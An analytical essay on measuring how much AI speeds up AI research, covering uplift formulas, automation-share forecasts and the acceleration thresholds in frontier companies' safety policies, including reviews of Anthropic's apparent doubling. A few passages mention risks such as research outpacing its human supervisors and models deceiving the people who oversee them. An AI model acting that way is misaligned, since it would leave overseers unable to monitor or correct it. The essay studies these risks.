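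Counts of code, like those in Epoch AI's study of Codex contributors, don't depend on self-reported productivity, but using them to measure productivity requires assuming that the extra code is useful. One reader of Kwa's estimate for Anthropic pointed out that if coding used to take half of researchers' time and code were useful only in fixed proportion to other work, output could never more than double. The eightfold increase that Anthropic reported means either that extra code can partly replace other work or that much of it has little value.

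Kokotajlo's central estimate of 2 falls between the experimental and survey results. It is a reasonable compromise but mostly a matter of judgement, because both kinds of evidence are known to be biased in the direction of their results.

### The share of research that AI can do

Kwa's February 2026 model for METR avoids named milestones and forecasts *f*, the share of AI research tasks that AI has automated. It has 8 parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model, and treats coding and research taste as one kind of work. If automated tasks take almost no time, people can concentrate on the rest, so the uplift to labour is

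uplift = 1 / (1 − *f*)

Kwa assumed that *f* was between 0.25 and 0.5 in January 2026, which gives an uplift of 1.33 to 2. In the median forecast, *f* passes 99% around 2032, which would make the uplift 100. By the same formula, the AC's coding uplifts of 20 and 32 correspond to AI doing 95% and 97% of the work.

The share rises along an S-shaped curve as AI gets more capable. Kwa measures capability by effective compute *E*, which is the amount of computing multiplied by the efficiency of the software:

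*f* / (1 − *f*) = (*E* / *E*₅₀)^*v*

Here *E*₅₀ is the level at which AI can do half of the tasks, and *v* sets how quickly further gains turn into automation. Going from 50% to 99% of the tasks multiplies the left side by 99, which takes about 1,000 to 240 million times as much effective compute over Kwa's range for *v*. Uncertainty about *v* and about how quickly software improvements get harder to find affects the date more than anything else in the model.

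The model has no conditions on copies, speed or compute share because Kwa assumes that once AI can do a task, it does it so much faster than people that the task never holds up research. If a company lacked the chips to run its agents, AI might be able to do 99% of the tasks while people still did many of them, and the formula would overstate the uplift.

Kwa also made the model conservative by assuming that AI never automates all of research and that faster work on one task can never make up for slow work on another. He still expects research output to be 300 to 3,000 times as high by 2035, with much of the increase coming from growing compute. With compute held fixed, his exponents on labour imply that a 100-fold uplift would speed up research only 1.6- to 5-fold.

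Using a share also requires deciding what counts as a task and how much weight each task gets. If the weights reflect how people spent their time before AI, writing routine code counts for much more than the few hours spent choosing the right experiment. Kwa suggests estimating the share from records of agents at work, by running randomised experiments or by asking staff. Two of these methods have produced very different figures for coding uplift.

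### Thresholds in company safety policies

AI companies use similar tests to decide when their own research has become dangerous enough to need stronger safeguards. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect in July 2026. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), a model can meet the policy's threshold for automated research if it can replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost. Anthropic can also meet the threshold if it sees, or expects to see, its models improve as much in one year as they normally would in two.

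For the acceleration test, Anthropic compares its progress both with what it would expect without significant help from AI and with the fastest sustained progress it has seen without such help. Automated research must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, so extra chips or staff alone would not be enough. Anthropic must also think the trend will probably lead to even greater acceleration.

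In version 3, it was unclear whether "doubling" meant twice the progress in AI capabilities or twice the productivity of Anthropic's researchers. Anthropic clarified in version 3.1 that it meant progress in capabilities, which is a much higher bar. If software accounts for half of AI progress and compute keeps growing at its old rate, software progress has to triple for overall progress to double, and researchers' productivity has to rise by more than that.

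OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework defines two levels of AI self-improvement. At the lower level, called High, AI helps as much as giving every researcher a strong mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how researchers worked in 2024. AI reaches the higher level, called Critical, either by being a superhuman research-scientist agent or by speeding up progress so that, for several months, a new generation of models takes a fifth of the time that the same improvement took in 2024. If compute kept growing at its old rate, software would have to improve nine times as fast to make overall progress five times as fast.

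The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also has both kinds of test. An AI reaches the automation threshold if it can fully automate the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at a roughly comparable total cost. A separate acceleration threshold is met when the company's use of AI has substantially sped up AI progress, for example to twice the 2020 to 2024 rate.

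The table shows which parts of a milestone each definition fixes.

| Test | Ability | Deployment | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| SC, original definition | The best engineer's coding | 30 times as many agents, 30 times the speed, 5% of compute | Estimated separately |
| AC | All the coding that the human staff does | 5% of compute | Calculated from the model |
| Anthropic, replacement | The work of all research scientists and engineers | Competitive cost | Not fixed |
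| Anthropic, acceleration | Not fixed | Not fixed | 2, for overall progress |
| OpenAI, High | The help of a mid-career research engineer | One assistant's worth of help for each researcher | Not fixed |
| OpenAI, Critical by ability | A superhuman research scientist | Not fixed | Not fixed |
| OpenAI, Critical by speedup | Not fixed | Not fixed | 5, for overall progress |
| Google DeepMind, automation | The work of any team improving AI | Comparable cost | Not fixed |
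| Google DeepMind, acceleration | Not fixed | Not fixed | About 2, for overall progress |

At the imaginary company, the cost limits used by Anthropic and Google DeepMind are much stricter than the AC's 5%. At $3.39 an hour, about 17 chips cost as much as an engineer who costs $500,000 a year. An AI that needed 100 chips to replace each engineer would qualify as an AC, but it would cost about six times as much as the engineer, which is too much to count as comparable. At a company with far fewer chips per engineer, the 5% limit could be stricter. Wages and chip prices also change how many chips a cost limit allows, but they don't affect the 5% limit.

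The replacement tests also differ in scale, since Anthropic's covers its entire research staff and Google DeepMind's refers to any one team. An AI that could do any team's job might pass Google DeepMind's test even if the company had enough chips to replace only a few teams at once.

### Has progress at Anthropic doubled?

Anthropic's acceleration test got its first serious trial in August 2026, when the company reported that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2" (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). In the private version of the report, its central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above 2.

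METR read both versions and calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report. It thought that calling this "roughly two" would have been more informative than calling it less than two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. According to Zinner, most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking they had not.

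METR published a broader study on the same day in November. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, reported that METR's researchers had spent about 11 weeks analysing internal data and interviewing employees. The researchers estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, and they thought AI assistance explained much of the increase. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives the comparison period as March 2024 to October 2025 and the confidence interval for the speedup as roughly 1.3 to 3.

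The public evidence rests mainly on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into a single measure. Mowshowitz notes that including recent unreleased models raised the estimated speedup from about 1.7 to about 1.9. The public models alone could be read as showing a single jump with no lasting change in pace.

Outsiders cannot check most of the rest. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers speed up. It adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. The finding is still useful evidence, because the evaluators saw the redacted material themselves and could disclose where their conclusions depended on it. But an interval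 from 1.3 to 3 is too wide to establish whether Anthropic is above or below 2, so the difference between 1.97 and 2 means very little.

On November 10, Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on its observations of current models. The day before, it had written in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it did not believe the model had met the threshold, though it was uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since the system card is about a single model and the filing is about where the company's research is heading. Anthropic did not disclose which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected from them or when.

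Counting expected progress makes sense for a safety policy. Benchmark scores measure models already built, so a trend in scores shows a doubling only months after research has sped up. Anthropic acknowledged in its filing that it had previously failed to notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. But under this approach, whether the milestone has been reached depends on the company's forecast, which outsiders are even less able to check than a measurement.

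Passing the threshold mostly sets goals for Anthropic rather than fixed limits. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company commits to pursue the relevant goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of plans for security, alignment and safeguards. According to Zinner, these goals include keeping records of critical AI development and using AI to watch for dangerous behaviour by employees and AI systems.

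### From a doubling back to labour

A measured speedup can also serve as evidence about uplift, by working backwards. In Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the METR researcher Ajeya Cotra, who did not work on the assessment, estimates how much faster Anthropic's researchers must be working if AI has doubled overall progress:

1. Overall progress comes from both software and training compute. If only software has sped up, it has to be going about 2.5 to 3 times as fast. Because the size and causes of the speedup are uncertain, Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3.
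2. Software progress in turn depends on both labour and experiment compute. If the two matter equally, the uplift to labour is the square of the speedup in software, or 4 to 9.
3. Faster research uses up the easy improvements sooner, so the uplift has to keep growing just to maintain the new pace. Cotra therefore puts today's figure at perhaps 10.

This is a serial uplift to all research labour. Cotra describes it as each researcher living through ten days for every day outside, and thinks Anthropic probably could not have matched it however many people it hired. She notes that it is close to the roughly 12-fold uplift Anthropic's staff informally report, though staff reports have proved unreliable before.

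If coding uplift was 10 in November 2026, the simple AI Futures model predicts that it would reach 20 about five months later, in spring 2027. Kokotajlo's estimate of 2 in the summer implied that it would reach 20 in spring 2028. Part of the gap may arise because Cotra's figure covers all research labour at one company and includes unreleased models. But AI helps with coding more than with any other part of research, so coding uplift alone should be higher than 10.

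Cotra's result depends heavily on the second step, which is the same disputed question of how well labour can make up for scarce chips. With the throughput formula and a ceiling of 20, making software progress 2.5 to 3 times as fast would take 17 to 34 times as much serial coding labour if research taste stayed the same. A 2.5-fold speedup would take about 14 times as much labour with the highest exponents in Kwa's February model and about 14,000 times as much with the lowest. Nobody thinks AI has multiplied Anthropic's labour by 14,000, so if AI labour caused most of the acceleration, the lowest exponents are probably wrong.

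### What each kind of test requires

A speedup threshold avoids the problem with the SC's multiplier because nobody has to estimate the speedup. Anthropic's acceleration threshold sets it at 2x by definition. Ten brilliant copies and 3 million mediocre ones both meet the threshold if they double the pace of research. Because the speedup is part of the definition, forecasters can't use the threshold to predict it. They can only forecast when the threshold will be reached and what the consequences will be.

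Such a threshold is also a poor measure of what the AI can do. A company could cross it just by giving its existing agents more chips, while another company with a more capable model could remain below it because it had too few chips to run many copies. Speedup is the right thing to measure if the danger is that research outpaces the people supervising it, but a company still has to test separately for dangerous abilities, such as deceiving the people who oversee the model.

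Applying the threshold requires an estimate of how fast progress would have been without AI. The past pace is an imperfect guide because ideas get harder to find while the numbers of chips and staff keep growing. Anthropic was fairly confident in August that its speedup in 2025 had come from causes other than AI, but thought AI had been a key factor in keeping the faster pace going. The change in pace alone would not have revealed this. OpenAI and Google DeepMind compared progress with fixed past periods, which makes the baseline clearer but doesn't separate AI's contribution from everything else.

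A replacement test is easier to picture, and a company could try part of it by giving one team's work to AI for a month and comparing the results and costs with those of a similar team. Google DeepMind's wording suits such a trial better than the AC does because it refers to any one team, and no company is likely to remove all its coders for a trial. But even a successful trial would not show how much research as a whole would speed up. In the example with 100 kinds of task, an AI that exactly matched the staff could bring an uplift of 2 or 34.

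Human coders' speed without AI is also getting harder to measure. The AC test compares AI alone with coders who have no AI, and METR's researchers already struggled in 2025 to find developers willing to do half of their tasks without AI. As fewer people work without it, a company will have to rely more on old records or estimates of how fast its coders used to be, even if it can measure the AI's output precisely.
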